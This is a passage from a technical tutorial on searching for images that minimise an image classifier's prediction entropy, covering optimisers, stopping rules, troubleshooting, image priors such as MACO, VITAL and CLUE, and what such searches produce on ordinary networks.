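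Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of gradients. According to *Introduction to deep learning* (2020), a typical setting of 0.9 covers about the last ten. Changes that reverse from step to step cancel out, while persistent ones build up, but momentum can carry the image past a good point.

*Optimization for deep learning* (2019) explains that Adam combines momentum with a separate rescaling for each variable, taken from the earlier method RMSProp. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them in the early steps. With this correction, the first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each pixel's gradient, not its size. Later, a pixel whose gradient keeps changing direction moves less than one whose gradient is steady. Because of the rescaling, Adam works well despite the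 weak entropy gradient near a uniform prediction, unless the gradient entries approach the tiny constant (usually 10^(−8)) that prevents division by zero.

The learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far Adam can move a pixel. The Toronto notebook's 100 steps of 0.005 allow a change of about 0.5, half the brightness range. Fleuret's 250 steps of 0.1 allow about 25, so his code has to rescale the result before displaying it.

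L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the surface from stored recent positions and gradients, as *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) sets out, and takes longer steps where the slope changes slowly. It tries a step length of 1 first and accepts a length only if the objective has fallen enough and the slope has levelled off enough. The method handles small and uneven gradients well, but random changes to the image or network between evaluations make its comparisons unreliable. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an early use by Szegedy and colleagues, who sought the smallest change to a photograph that would give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1.

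Langevin updates add fresh random noise ξ to each plain step:

x_new = x − ε ∇H(x) + √(2εT) ξ,

where the temperature T sets the strength of the noise. The noise pushes the image off exact ties and out of shallow dips, but it also leaves grain in the picture unless the last steps omit it. After many small steps within a limited pixel range, the search visits images with a density proportional to exp(−H/T). With ten classes and T = 1, the most certain image is only ten times as likely as the most uncertain one, so the search mostly wanders where there is most room. A lower temperature strengthens the pull towards certainty.

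An evolutionary search changes images at random and keeps those that score better, so it needs no gradient. Nguyen and colleagues began with uniform noise, gave each pixel value a 10% chance of mutating, halved that rate every 1,000 generations and kept the best image found so far for each class. Mutating pixels independently favours static. They also evolved small networks that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) applies a genetic algorithm to the codes of an image generator, using only the codes and the responses they produce. Estimating a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would be slow, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels needs 3,072 extra evaluations per step.

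### Comparisons and documented settings

Few studies compare optimisers under equal conditions. *Inspirational Adversarial Image Generation* (2019) does, but it adjusts the input code of an image generator rather than the pixels. Adam and L-BFGS reached the lowest losses, followed by gradient-free methods and then random search. Each step of a gradient method took about five times as long as a gradient-free step. In a study with human judges, gradient methods seemed best for finding related faces, but two gradient-free methods did better on fashion images, so a lower loss did not always mean better images.

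The remaining settings are chosen mostly from experience. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which attacks classifiers with small changes to photographs, uses between 100 and 10,000 iterations and calls the choice of optimiser "far less important" than using an iterative method at all. Practitioners differ on reducing the step size during a run. *The Mind's Eye* (2021) lowers it linearly. Nguyen and colleagues used step sizes of 11, 6 and 1 in successive phases of 150 steps, so that later phases would refine the object from the first phase instead of drawing new ones. Both also changed the amount of smoothing during the run, so their results don't isolate the effect of the step size schedule. *Image Generation with Classification Models I* reports no substantial improvement from lowering the step size or from normalising the gradient.

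The table lists some complete settings, all from targeted searches. One comes from the forum thread *Learning the image to maximize goldfish category*, whose author reported a loss of zero and an image that still looked like noise.

| Source | Quantity raised | Start | Update | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleuret | Logit for "paper towel", with a smoothness penalty | Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | Adam, 0.1 | 250 |
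| University of Toronto | Log probability of "Samoyed" | Strong noise, cut off at 0 and 1 | Adam, 0.005 | 100 |
| *Learning the image to maximize goldfish category* | Log probability of "goldfish" | Standard normal noise | Plain, 0.05 | 1,000 |
| *Image Generation with Classification Models I* | A class logit, with a penalty on pixel values | Uniform noise from 0.50 to 0.54 | Plain, 0.15 | 100 |
| *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* | Average activation of a hidden channel | Random pixels | Divided by standard deviation, 0.1 | 10 |
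| Nguyen and colleagues | Probability of a class | Average image plus noise of 1/255 | Gradient ascent | Until 99.99% confidence |

Adam, starting from faint noise, is a sensible default for a first entropy search because it makes the step size much easier to choose. Advice from network training about which optimiser generalises best doesn't apply, because it concerns accuracy on new images, and a pixel search has no equivalent.

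### A run worked by hand

Plain descent on the two-pixel classifier can continue from (0.2, 0.1) with a step size of 1. After each step, any pixel above 1 is set to 1.

| Step | Image | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.200, 0.100) | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 1 | (0.345, 0.203) | 0.439 | 1.037 |
| 2 | (0.562, 0.353) | 0.490 | 0.961 |
| 3 | (0.821, 0.506) | 0.541 | 0.874 |
| 4 | (1, 0.604) | 0.572 | 0.821 |
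| 7 | (1, 0.768) | 0.539 | 0.811 |
| 10 | (1, 1) | 0.488 | 0.791 |

The entropy falls at every step, but the confidence peaks at step 4 and then declines. The first pixel has reached its limit by then, so the search can lower the entropy further only by raising the second pixel. This lowers the third class's probability but also brings the second class's probability level with the first's. The run ends at (1, 1), where the probabilities are (0.488, 0.488, 0.024). The image (1, 0) has a higher confidence, 0.665, but also a higher entropy, 0.832.

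If the pixels can go up to 3, the same starting image leads to a different result. The second pixel rises to 0.62, then falls to zero as the first class's lead grows. After 12 steps the search reaches (3, 0), with an entropy of 0.207 and a confidence of 0.950. A tie at (3, 3) would have an entropy of 0.694, and raising the pixel limit could not reduce it below ln 2 (about 0.693).

The stopping rule therefore has to check confidence as well as entropy. Reaching a strict entropy threshold guarantees high confidence, but if a run stops because the entropy has settled or the steps have run out, confidence may still be low.

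### When to stop and what to record

A practical stopping rule has a success condition, a test for convergence and a limit on the number of steps. A study might count a run as successful once the classifier's confidence reaches 99.99%, the threshold Nguyen and colleagues used. With 1,000 classes, this corresponds to an entropy between about 0.0010 and 0.0017 nats, depending on how the remaining 0.01% is divided among the other classes.

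Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer a convergence test that carries over easily to entropy searches. They designed it to find out why searches for misleading changes to an input fail. Under this test, a search has not converged if the lowest loss reached so far has fallen over the last ten steps by at least 1% of its total fall. This relative threshold suits an entropy search because the entropy falls slowly at first. If the entropy has dropped by only 0.001 nats, but half of that drop came in the last ten steps, the search continues under this test, while a fixed minimum improvement might end it.

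The search should return the best image it found, which may not be the last. Pintor and colleagues found that widely used attack code in four Python libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded. In an entropy search, the best image depends on whether "best" means lowest entropy or highest confidence. In the hand-worked run, entropy is lowest at step 10 and confidence is highest at step 4, so it makes sense to save both images.

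The record of each run should include the random seed, the optimiser settings, the reason for stopping, and the entropy, confidence and two largest logits at regular intervals. The label at each step is also worth keeping. Fleuret logged it while changing a photograph of a Weimaraner to make its original label less probable. The prediction changed from Weimaraner to Labrador retriever at step 2, to brush kangaroo at step 5 and to sundial at step 7. A targeted search needs the same record because the network may not give the final image the target label. Using their penalties, Nguyen and colleagues produced images for "grocery store" that the network labelled most confidently as "custard apple" or "fig".

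### Many starts, and what a tally of labels measures

A single run reveals little about what else the search could have found. Erhan and colleagues got matching results from most of their nine starts, but their images were tiny. *Image Generation with Classification Models I* used a larger network and got different parts of a tractor from different starts, sometimes the tyre tread and sometimes the smokestack, while the class "keyboard" kept producing the same arrangement of keys. If 5% of starts lead to a particular kind of endpoint, a researcher needs 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

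Counting how many endpoints have each label measures how many of the chosen starts fall into that label's basin of attraction under the chosen optimiser, not the size of its decision region. The two-pixel classifier shows how much these counts can differ from the regions' sizes. If the pixels run from −1 to 1, the third label covers 37.5% of the square and the first two cover 31.25% each.

Suppose every search starts from very faint noise around (0, 0). There, the entropy gradient is three times as strong along the diagonal x1 = x2 as perpendicular to it, so plain descent pulls nearly every run towards the diagonal. About half the runs reach (−1, −1), where the third label has a confidence of 91%. The other half reach (1, 1), where the first two labels tie. Almost no run ends with either of these two labels clearly ahead, although together they cover most of the square. Code that breaks ties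 by list order would count all the tied runs under the first label and none under the second.

Sign descent from the same noise gives different results. About 40% of runs end with the third label, 40% at the tie, and 10% each with the first and second labels. The two methods can reach different labels even from the same starting point. From (0.1, −0.18), plain steps of size 1 end at the third label with 91% confidence, while sign steps of 0.1 end at the first with 67%.

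Moving the noise also changes the counts, because starts close to (0.9, −0.5) all lie in the first label's region and end there. A report of the counts should therefore include the distribution of starts, the optimiser, the pixel limits and the number of runs that failed to finish. Repeating the runs with another optimiser and another kind of noise shows how much the counts depend on these choices. A researcher can estimate what share of random images carries each label by classifying random images, without any search.

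### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The most common complaint is that the classifier is nearly certain and the picture still looks like noise. According to a reply in the goldfish thread, the network can respond to scattered cues for a goldfish that never form one. That is probably right, but the code also converts standard normal values to 8-bit brightness without clipping. About two thirds of these values lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and the conversion typically turns those into unrelated shades. The original poster also started from a goldfish photograph and saw no change, as one would expect if tiny changes were enough to lower the entropy. Subtracting the starting image from the result and magnifying the difference shows what the search changed.

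The Toronto notebook, which also produces a poor image of a Samoyed, has two further faults. It leaves AlexNet in training mode, so dropout (the random disabling of units during training) makes the gradient noisy. It also clips the pixels inside the calculation instead of after each step, so a value that moves outside the range gets a zero gradient, which can't bring it back.

*Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) notes that extreme pixels and high-frequency patterns can themselves produce high activations. A noisy final image may therefore come from a search that worked correctly. If so, changing the optimiser is unlikely to help, and the image needs a constraint.

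Several of the checks below adapt those of Pintor and colleagues.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy stays near its maximum | Nearly uniform prediction, or steps too small | Use Adam or normalised steps; try new noise |
| Gradient is zero or undefined | Exact tie, saturated softmax, logarithm of zero, or a component without a usable derivative | Add noise; compute log probabilities directly; approximate the component's derivative by the identity |
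| Objective varies by 10% or more among images within 0.001 of each other | Dropout or other randomness, or an unstable gradient | Switch to evaluation mode; average over several random passes or small perturbations |
| Entropy jumps up and down | Steps too large, or too much momentum | Reduce either one |
| Entropy is still falling at the last step | Too few steps | Continue until the convergence test passes |
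| Entropy settles but confidence is near 50% | Two classes tie | Inspect the top two logits; change the start or use an objective that favours one class |
| The last image is worse than an earlier one | Overshooting or added noise | Save the best image during the run |
| Certainty is high but the image hardly changes | Tiny changes are enough, or the display is wrong | Magnify the difference; check the conversion to brightness values |
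| Pixels leave the range and never return | Clipping inside the calculation | Clip the stored image after each step |
| The saved image gets a different label | Rounding, or different preprocessing | Search through the full pipeline; classify the saved file again |
| Nearly all runs give one label | Similar starts, or one dominant basin | Vary the noise and the optimiser before interpreting the tally |
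| Searches fail even without pixel limits | Poor local optima | Change the objective |

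## Constraining the image

If a search works correctly but ends at an image that looks like noise, it often helps to limit which images the search can reach, or can reach easily. An image prior is any penalty, parameterisation or generative model that keeps a search near natural-looking images. Constraints range in strength from limits on pixel brightness to a neural network that can generate little except, say, digits. An unconstrained search can move far from the training data, where a large family of classifiers becomes certain in almost every direction.

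### Certainty far from the training data

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. If ReLUs and max pooling are the only nonlinear parts before softmax, the network up to that point is piecewise affine. It divides input space into a finite number of flat-sided linear regions, and inside each one every logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values. Linear regions differ from decision regions, since many linear regions can share a label and a decision boundary can cut through a linear region.

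Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input drives such a network's confidence to one. If we multiply every pixel value of an image x by α, there is a class k for which

p_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical pixel weights within any linear region. If two leading classes did, their logits would stay a fixed distance apart however large the pixel values became. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. The word "almost" excludes a set of inputs with zero volume, such as those for which two classes' logits grow at exactly the same rate. The theorem also requires that pixel values can grow without limit.

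The proof follows the ray that αx traces out from the origin as α increases. Each linear region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The ray therefore can't leave a region and come back later, because the stretch in between would have to belong to that region too. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one. From then on,

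z_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k,

where v_k holds the pixel weights of class k in that region, ⟨v_k, x⟩ is the weighted sum, and a_k is a constant. The class with the largest weighted sum gains on every other class at a steady rate, and softmax turns this growing lead into a probability approaching one. If the leader of ten classes starts level with its nine rivals and gains 0.5 on each of them per unit of α, its confidence reaches 99.9% when α is about 18.

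This result carries over to entropy, because with a fixed number of classes, entropy approaches zero as one probability approaches one. The entropy of a ReLU network's output therefore has no minimum when the image is unconstrained. We could even skip the gradient and multiply the starting image by a large number.

The effect depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also analysed networks whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, and showed that these networks' predictions become nearly uniform far from the data. The theorem doesn't cover vision transformers, which are not piecewise affine because they multiply parts of their input together.

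To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs had values above 1 and so were no longer valid images. But when the researchers cut the values back to between 0 and 1, the networks still had over 95% confidence in at least 98.7% of them. At a factor of 28.1, this cut sets about 96% of the values to exactly 1, which leaves an almost white picture with scattered darker specks. The theorem doesn't apply to bounded images, but bounds alone evidently did little to prevent false certainty. (Training that penalises confidence on noise helped considerably.)

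### Keeping pixels in range

The simplest way to keep an image valid is to clip it after each step:

x ← min(1, max(0, x − ε ∇H(x))).

A pixel at its limit stays there until its gradient changes sign, as the first pixel did in the hand-worked run, and can then move away at full speed. The alternative is to write each pixel as a sigmoid,

x = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)),

and search over u, which can take any value. The pixel then always stays strictly between 0 and 1, so optimisers that use momentum or estimate curvature can run without interruption.

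The sigmoid slows pixels down near black and white, because the derivative of x with respect to u is x(1 − x). Plain descent on u applies this factor twice, once in the gradient and once in converting the step back to brightness. A pixel at 0.99 therefore moves about 640 times more slowly than a mid-grey pixel with the same brightness gradient. Adam removes one factor, leaving a ratio of about 25. Exact black requires u to be minus infinity, so a search that starts from a handwritten digit must first lighten the digit's background slightly.

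Clipping tends to leave more pixels at exactly 0 or 1, but neither method makes static less likely, since static can lie entirely within the valid range.

### Penalties and balls

A norm penalty discourages large pixel values. The search minimises

H(x) + λ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, usually measured from mid-grey or from the average training image. Simonyan and colleagues used this penalty in their targeted searches. With entropy, λ also limits how certain the endpoint can be. Suppose there are two classes and one pixel, whose value x equals the first class's logit lead. Entropy pushes x outwards with strength p(1 − p)x, where p is the first class's probability, and the penalty pulls it back with strength 2λx. The two balance when

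p(1 − p) = 2λ.

The search stops at 99.0% confidence with λ = 0.005 and at 88.7% with λ = 0.05. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, any λ above 0.125 keeps the search at a uniform prediction. Targeted cross-entropy pushes with a strength of 0.5 even at the uniform prediction, so it moves the image whatever λ is. A penalty weight copied from a targeted search could therefore prevent an entropy search from starting. One remedy is to start with a weak penalty and strengthen it once one class leads.

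An L1 penalty, on the sum of the pixels' absolute values, pushes every nonzero pixel towards zero with equal force, so weak marks disappear completely. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses an L1 penalty of weight 0.0001 to encourage dark backgrounds in images that activate parts of a network for neuron pictures.

A ball sets a hard limit on the distance from a reference image x0:

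‖x − x0‖ ≤ r.

If a step takes the image outside the ball, the code moves it back to the nearest point in the ball. With Euclidean distance, the code shrinks the total change to length r. If distance is the largest change to any single pixel, the code clips each pixel's change to between −r and r.

Hein and colleagues ran an untargeted search with the second kind of ball. Starting from smoothed noise, they took 200 steps to raise the highest class probability, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. Across four ordinary networks, the search raised average confidence on the noise from between 0.46 and 0.83 to 1.000. In their published examples, made with 40 steps, the altered images don't resemble digits or photographs. So even a ball that keeps the image close to its starting point may contain many unrecognisable images that the classifier labels with certainty.

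### Smoothness and random transformations

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(x) = Σ |x_(i+1,j) − x_(i,j)| + |x_(i,j+1) − x_(i,j)|.

For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, uniform noise has a total variation of about 33,300, while a picture that is half black and half white has only 224. Adding total variation to the objective therefore penalises noise heavily but still allows sharp edges. If the penalty uses squared differences between neighbouring pixels instead of absolute ones, a sudden jump from black to white still adds 224, but spreading the jump evenly over ten pixel steps reduces this to 22.4, so minimising the objective favours blurred outlines.

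Blurring the image after every few steps also removes fine detail. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that penalties and blurring suppress genuine edges along with noise. A bilateral filter preserves edges better because it mostly averages neighbouring pixels of similar brightness. One can also smooth the gradient instead of the image, which still allows fine detail if the gradient consistently favours it.

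Random transformations require the pattern to work in more than one position. The search minimises

E_τ [H(τ(x))],

the average entropy over random shifts, rotations, scalings or crops τ. Shifting a checkerboard of single pixels by one pixel turns it into its own negative, so a pattern that raises a logit in one position tends to lower it in the next. A broad patch hardly changes under the same shift. The main cost is computation, because each step needs several passes through the network. Small crops may also encourage repetition, since each crop then needs its own evidence for a class.

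An untargeted search must also specify whether to average the entropies or the predictions across shifts. If half the shifts make the classifier certain of "cat" and the other half make it certain of "dog", the average entropy is zero, but the entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.69 nats. Minimising the entropy of the averaged prediction therefore favours an image that keeps one label under every shift. A targeted search avoids the problem because it uses the same class for every shift.

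### Building the image from waves

The Fourier transform, F, writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). Instead of adjusting pixels, the search can adjust a set of coefficients z and construct the image as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels and ⊙ multiplies each coefficient by its own weight from w. The weights are larger for low frequencies, and a common choice is one divided by the frequency. A plain gradient step then changes a wave 100 times less than one of a tenth its frequency, if their gradients are equal. With Adam the ratio is about ten.

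This parameterisation can still produce any image, because every weight is above zero. It only makes broad shapes form faster than fine texture during optimisation, and *Feature Visualization* combined it with random transformations to produce its pictures. The advantage fades on newer networks. Fel and colleagues found that Fourier images for a vision transformer had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

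Their own method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), turns the preference into a hard constraint:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)), with r = average of |F(x′)| over real photographs x′.

The search can change only the phases, φ, while every magnitude in r stays fixed at its average over the photographs. Fel and colleagues chose to vary phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase. The search also adds random noise and takes crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

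Fixing every magnitude also fixes the image's Euclidean norm, so the search can't keep moving outwards as it can in the theorem, though individual pixels can still leave the valid range. The constraint also rules out some legitimate images, such as regular stripes across the whole picture, which would put most of their energy into a few frequencies. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a network's reliance on a misleading feature may require a spectrum unlike that of photographs.

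MACO was compared with the Fourier method and with pixel-space optimisation on three networks, using 500 class images for each. MACO's images were only slightly closer to photographs by a common measure of image statistics (a distance of 231, against 250 for the Fourier method, on one transformer). But other classifiers recognised them much more often. Six classifiers gave the intended label to 82–97% of the MACO images made from a ResNet, compared with 20–64% of the Fourier images.

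Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images helped people predict a network's behaviour. After seeing a class image, participants looked at two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy they thought would activate the class more. Among 174 participants, those who saw MACO images chose correctly more often than those who saw Fourier images. The Fourier images gave no significant advantage over seeing no class image.

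Removing MACO's crops and noise raised the average class logit from 5.05 to 11.7, but also increased the images' distance to photographs from 208 to 325. The search reached higher scores when the images could be less natural.

### Summing many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build an image from layers of different sizes, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)).

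P_r is a layer of r by r pixels, which the code enlarges to full size before adding the layers. Like a sigmoid, tanh keeps the result in range. Changing the single-pixel layer changes the brightness of the whole picture, so its gradient is the sum of contributions from every pixel. Broad changes that help everywhere therefore happen quickly. As with the Fourier parameterisation, every image remains possible, since the largest layer alone can produce any image.

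Fort and Whitaker maximised the similarity between an image and a written description, rather than optimising entropy or a class probability. They measured similarity with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors. They took 100 steps, each averaging over 32 noisy copies shifted by up to 56 pixels. They also included a negatively weighted description, "Optical Character Recognition", to keep words from appearing in the picture, which adds another human preference to the result.

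In a comparison on one subject, optimising pixels directly produced noise, adding shifts, noise and several CLIP models produced some structure, and only the full method produced a coherent picture. The images also had roughly the same balance of frequencies as photographs. Most of the other evidence is example images that weren't rated by people or independent classifiers. Fort and Whitaker report that quality varies between runs and descriptions. The formula could also be used to minimise entropy, but good results with CLIP don't show that it would produce recognisable objects with an ordinary classifier.

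### Matching the features of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those of real photographs, rather than maximising the class score. To visualise a class, it uses training images of that class as the real photographs.

The method sorts a feature's activations in the generated image and in a reference photograph, then matches them by rank. For example, if the activations at three places are 3, 0 and 1 in the generated image and 0, 2 and 5 in the photograph, the targets for the generated image are 5, 0 and 2. The loss is the average squared difference, here 5/3. The positions don't have to match, but a texture that repeats across the whole picture produces too many high activations, which increases the loss. Smaller penalties on total variation and the Euclidean norm reduce the remaining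 noise.

Görgün and colleagues checked whether each image received its intended label from the network that had guided the search and from CLIP, which had played no part in it. They included DeepInversion, an older method that raises the class score while matching simpler feature statistics. It doesn't work on transformers.

| Method | ResNet50, own label | ResNet50, CLIP label | ViT-L-32, own label | ViT-L-32, CLIP label |
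|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | n/a | n/a |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | n/a | 69.1% | n/a | 65.8% |

ResNet50 gave the wrong label to more than 70% of the MACO images it had been used to make. This seems at odds with the high recognition rates that Fel and colleagues reported, but the two groups used different networks and settings, and each was testing its own method. In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL images higher and described them in words closer to the correct class name.

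Photographs of the class strongly influence these images. The images show which features of those photographs the network responds to, but may leave out strange patterns that would also make it certain. The method is less suited to an entropy search, which has no chosen class to supply the reference photographs. They could come from a mixture of classes, but the result would then show little about any particular class.

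### Searching the code of a generator

An image generator can also serve as the prior. The search leaves both the generator G and the classifier fixed and adjusts only the code z, the short list of numbers that G turns into an image:

minimise H(G(z)) + λ‖z‖².

Backpropagation continues from the pixels through the generator to the code z. The penalty keeps z near the codes used to train the generator, because the generator may produce meaningless images from codes further away. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a generator this way for targeted searches.

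A generator that takes a code of 20 numbers can produce only images that lie on a surface of at most 20 dimensions within the 784-dimensional space of 28×28 images. This excludes nearly all static and any object the generator never learned to produce. Fel and colleagues avoided learned generators because it is impossible to separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's.

### Reducing uncertainty near a given image

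CLUE (counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations), introduced in *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020), uses a generator to minimise uncertainty directly. It is meant to find the smallest realistic change to an input that would make a model certain about it. For instance, closing a gap in the outline of an ambiguous digit might remove the model's uncertainty.

They used Bayesian neural networks, which keep many plausible sets of weights instead of one. For handwritten digits, they averaged the predictions from 300 sets of weights and computed the entropy of the average. This entropy combines the average entropy of the individual predictions with the disagreement between them. An ordinary classifier has only one set of weights, so a search on it can't detect this disagreement.

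The generator is a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that turns an image into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. CLUE starts from the code of the original image x0 and minimises

L(z) = H(G(z)) + λ‖G(z) − x0‖₁,

where the second term is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. An optional further term keeps the prediction close to the original one, but the main experiments left it out. The search uses Adam with a step size of 0.1 for between 3 and 35 iterations. It stops early if L falls by less than 1% of its starting value in each of three consecutive iterations.

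Antorán and colleagues applied CLUE to handwritten digits and four tables of data on law students, criminal reoffending, wine quality and credit. They selected roughly the most uncertain fifth of the test examples from each dataset. Two of the tables required numerical predictions, so for those they minimised the standard deviation instead of the entropy.

For comparison, a single step down the entropy gradient in the original input space lowered the classifier's entropy on a digit but produced what looked like noise, including marks on background pixels that are black in every training image. This is direct evidence that an entropy search over pixels can make a classifier more certain without making the digit any clearer.

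To test whether CLUE removes real ambiguity, "Getting a CLUE" uses data whose true uncertainty can be computed. It trains a separate generator on the real data, treats that generator as the true source, and draws artificial examples from it. It then trains a new classifier and autoencoder on these examples. If a change to an image merely exploits a flaw in the classifier, the label remains uncertain under the true source.

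*Getting a CLUE* scores each method from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) on how much true uncertainty it removes and how little it changes the input. For ambiguity in the digit data itself, CLUE scored 0.27, a method that replaces selected pixels with a generator's predictions scored 0.50, and the gradient step scored 0.68. On wine data, which has only 11 measurements per wine, the gradient step did better than CLUE, scoring 0.03 against 0.14. The generator therefore seems most useful when the input has many dimensions.

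A user study with machine-learning graduate students used two of the tabular datasets, not images. Participants saw an example the model was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. Ten participants were assigned to each method of choosing the certain example, and each answered 18 questions. Their average accuracy was 82% when CLUE supplied the certain example, 62% when a person chose it, 62% when it was random and 53% when it came from a gradient step. The differences were statistically significant, but the groups were small and the result may not extend to images.

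Like any entropy search, CLUE does not specify the final label. When Antorán and colleagues added a little noise to the starting code, the search sometimes turned the same ambiguous digit into different digits, each close to the original. From a few starting codes, it did not reduce the entropy much.

*Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends the method in three ways. δ-CLUE looks for several answers within a ball around the original code, and ∇-CLUE optimises directly for variety among them. GLAM-CLUE summarises the changes across many inputs, so someone auditing a model doesn't have to search separately for each one.

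### How much of the picture comes from the prior

A stronger prior gives more recognisable images, but more of what people recognise then comes from the prior. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, express this trade-off as a formula. If p(x) is the distribution of natural images and s(x) is the score of interest, they draw images from

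q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the total probability one. Of all distributions with the same average score, this one is the closest to p (in the sense of Kullback–Leibler divergence). With β = 0, the classifier has no influence. As β grows, the score matters more and the images can move further from natural ones.

For an entropy search, s(x) is −H(x). With ten classes, the classifier can make one image at most 10^β times more likely relative to another. The same limit applied to the Langevin updates, with 1/T in place of β. If the prior makes a natural digit 10^100 times more likely than an image of static, the classifier's certainty can't make the static more likely than the digit unless β exceeds 100. A logit has no such limit, so a logit search can overcome a strong prior at a smaller β.

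Zhou and colleagues object that MACO and VITAL search for a single best image, which may be unlike typical images that activate the feature. They instead sample images with a diffusion model (a generator that gradually turns noise into a picture), adding the score's gradient during generation. They applied this to internal features of DINOv3, a large vision model, not to class entropy. Sampling makes the balance explicit but doesn't remove the prior's influence, because the diffusion model still determines whatever the score doesn't.

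Antorán and colleagues found that the prior alone can lower the classifier's entropy. When they passed ambiguous digits through a low-capacity autoencoder without running any search, the entropy fell significantly, because the autoencoder couldn't reproduce the unusual details and returned cleaner digits. A more capable autoencoder preserved more of the original uncertainty, and CLUE reached the same final entropy with smaller changes. Anyone using a generator should therefore record the entropy after encoding and decoding, before the search begins.

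A more general test keeps the prior fixed and changes the classifier:

1. Choose the prior, starting images, random seeds, optimiser and number of steps.
2. Run the search on the trained classifier.
3. Repeat it on a network of the same design with random weights.
4. Repeat it with no classifier, using only the penalties or the generator.
5. Mix the images together and ask people, or an independent classifier, to name what they show.

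If people could name a digit in 95% of the images from the trained classifier and 90% of those from the random network, the prior would be responsible for most of the recognisability. The classifier may still have determined which digit appeared, so the next step would be to measure how often people's answers match its label. With ten equally common digits, chance agreement would be 10%. If instead the images from the random network look like noise while those from the trained classifier show objects, the objects depend on what the classifier learned. The run without a classifier helps separate the effect of the prior from the effect of the network's design, which can favour certain patterns even before training.

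Random networks often make nearly uniform predictions, so the entropy gradient is tiny and any penalty dominates it. The comparison with the trained network is fairer if their logits are multiplied by a constant, so that they vary about as much on noise as the trained network's do.

Shuffling the class names is a useful control for a targeted search, because a search for "goldfish" should then produce an image of something else. It can't serve as a control for an entropy search. Entropy doesn't depend on which probability belongs to which name, so shuffling the names would leave every gradient and image unchanged.

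Comparing several trained classifiers is easier than randomising one, and there are published examples. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models produced particularly bad images with the same method, for no obvious reason, so their layered parameterisation alone can't explain the good ones. Görgün and colleagues applied VITAL to five networks, and CLIP recognised between 56% and 68% of the images from each. The reference photographs also showed the intended classes, so this consistency could come from the photographs as much as from the networks. Repeating the search with random weights and the same photographs would help separate the two.

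## What the search produces from ordinary classifiers

Without a strong image prior, searches on classifiers trained in the usual way mostly end at images that people can't recognise, even when the classifier gives one label a probability near 1. Nearly all the published searches are targeted. Their endpoints have low entropy, but we can't infer from them which of these images an untargeted search would reach, or how often.

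### From linear templates to deep digit classifiers

The simplest digit classifier is linear. Each logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixels, z_k = ⟨w_k, x⟩ + b_k, so the gradient of z_k with respect to the pixels is w_k for every image. We can display w_k as a picture of 28 by 28 pixels. A search that raises the logit keeps adding this picture to the image, while an entropy search adds a mixture of ten such pictures:

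−∇H(x) = Σ_j p_j(ln p_j + H) w_j.

Near certainty, the mixture is mostly the leading class's picture minus those of its closest rivals.

These pictures can resemble digits because training forms them by adding and subtracting images of digits. Suppose the weights start at zero and the training set has equal numbers of each digit. The classifier then gives every class a probability of 0.1, and the first training step adds 0.9 times each image of class k to w_k and subtracts 0.1 times every other image. The sum is proportional to the average image of class k minus the average of all the digits. For the class "0" this gives a bright ring with a dark centre, where other digits usually have ink. If a pixel is blank in every training image, its weight stays at zero, so the search doesn't change any starting noise there.

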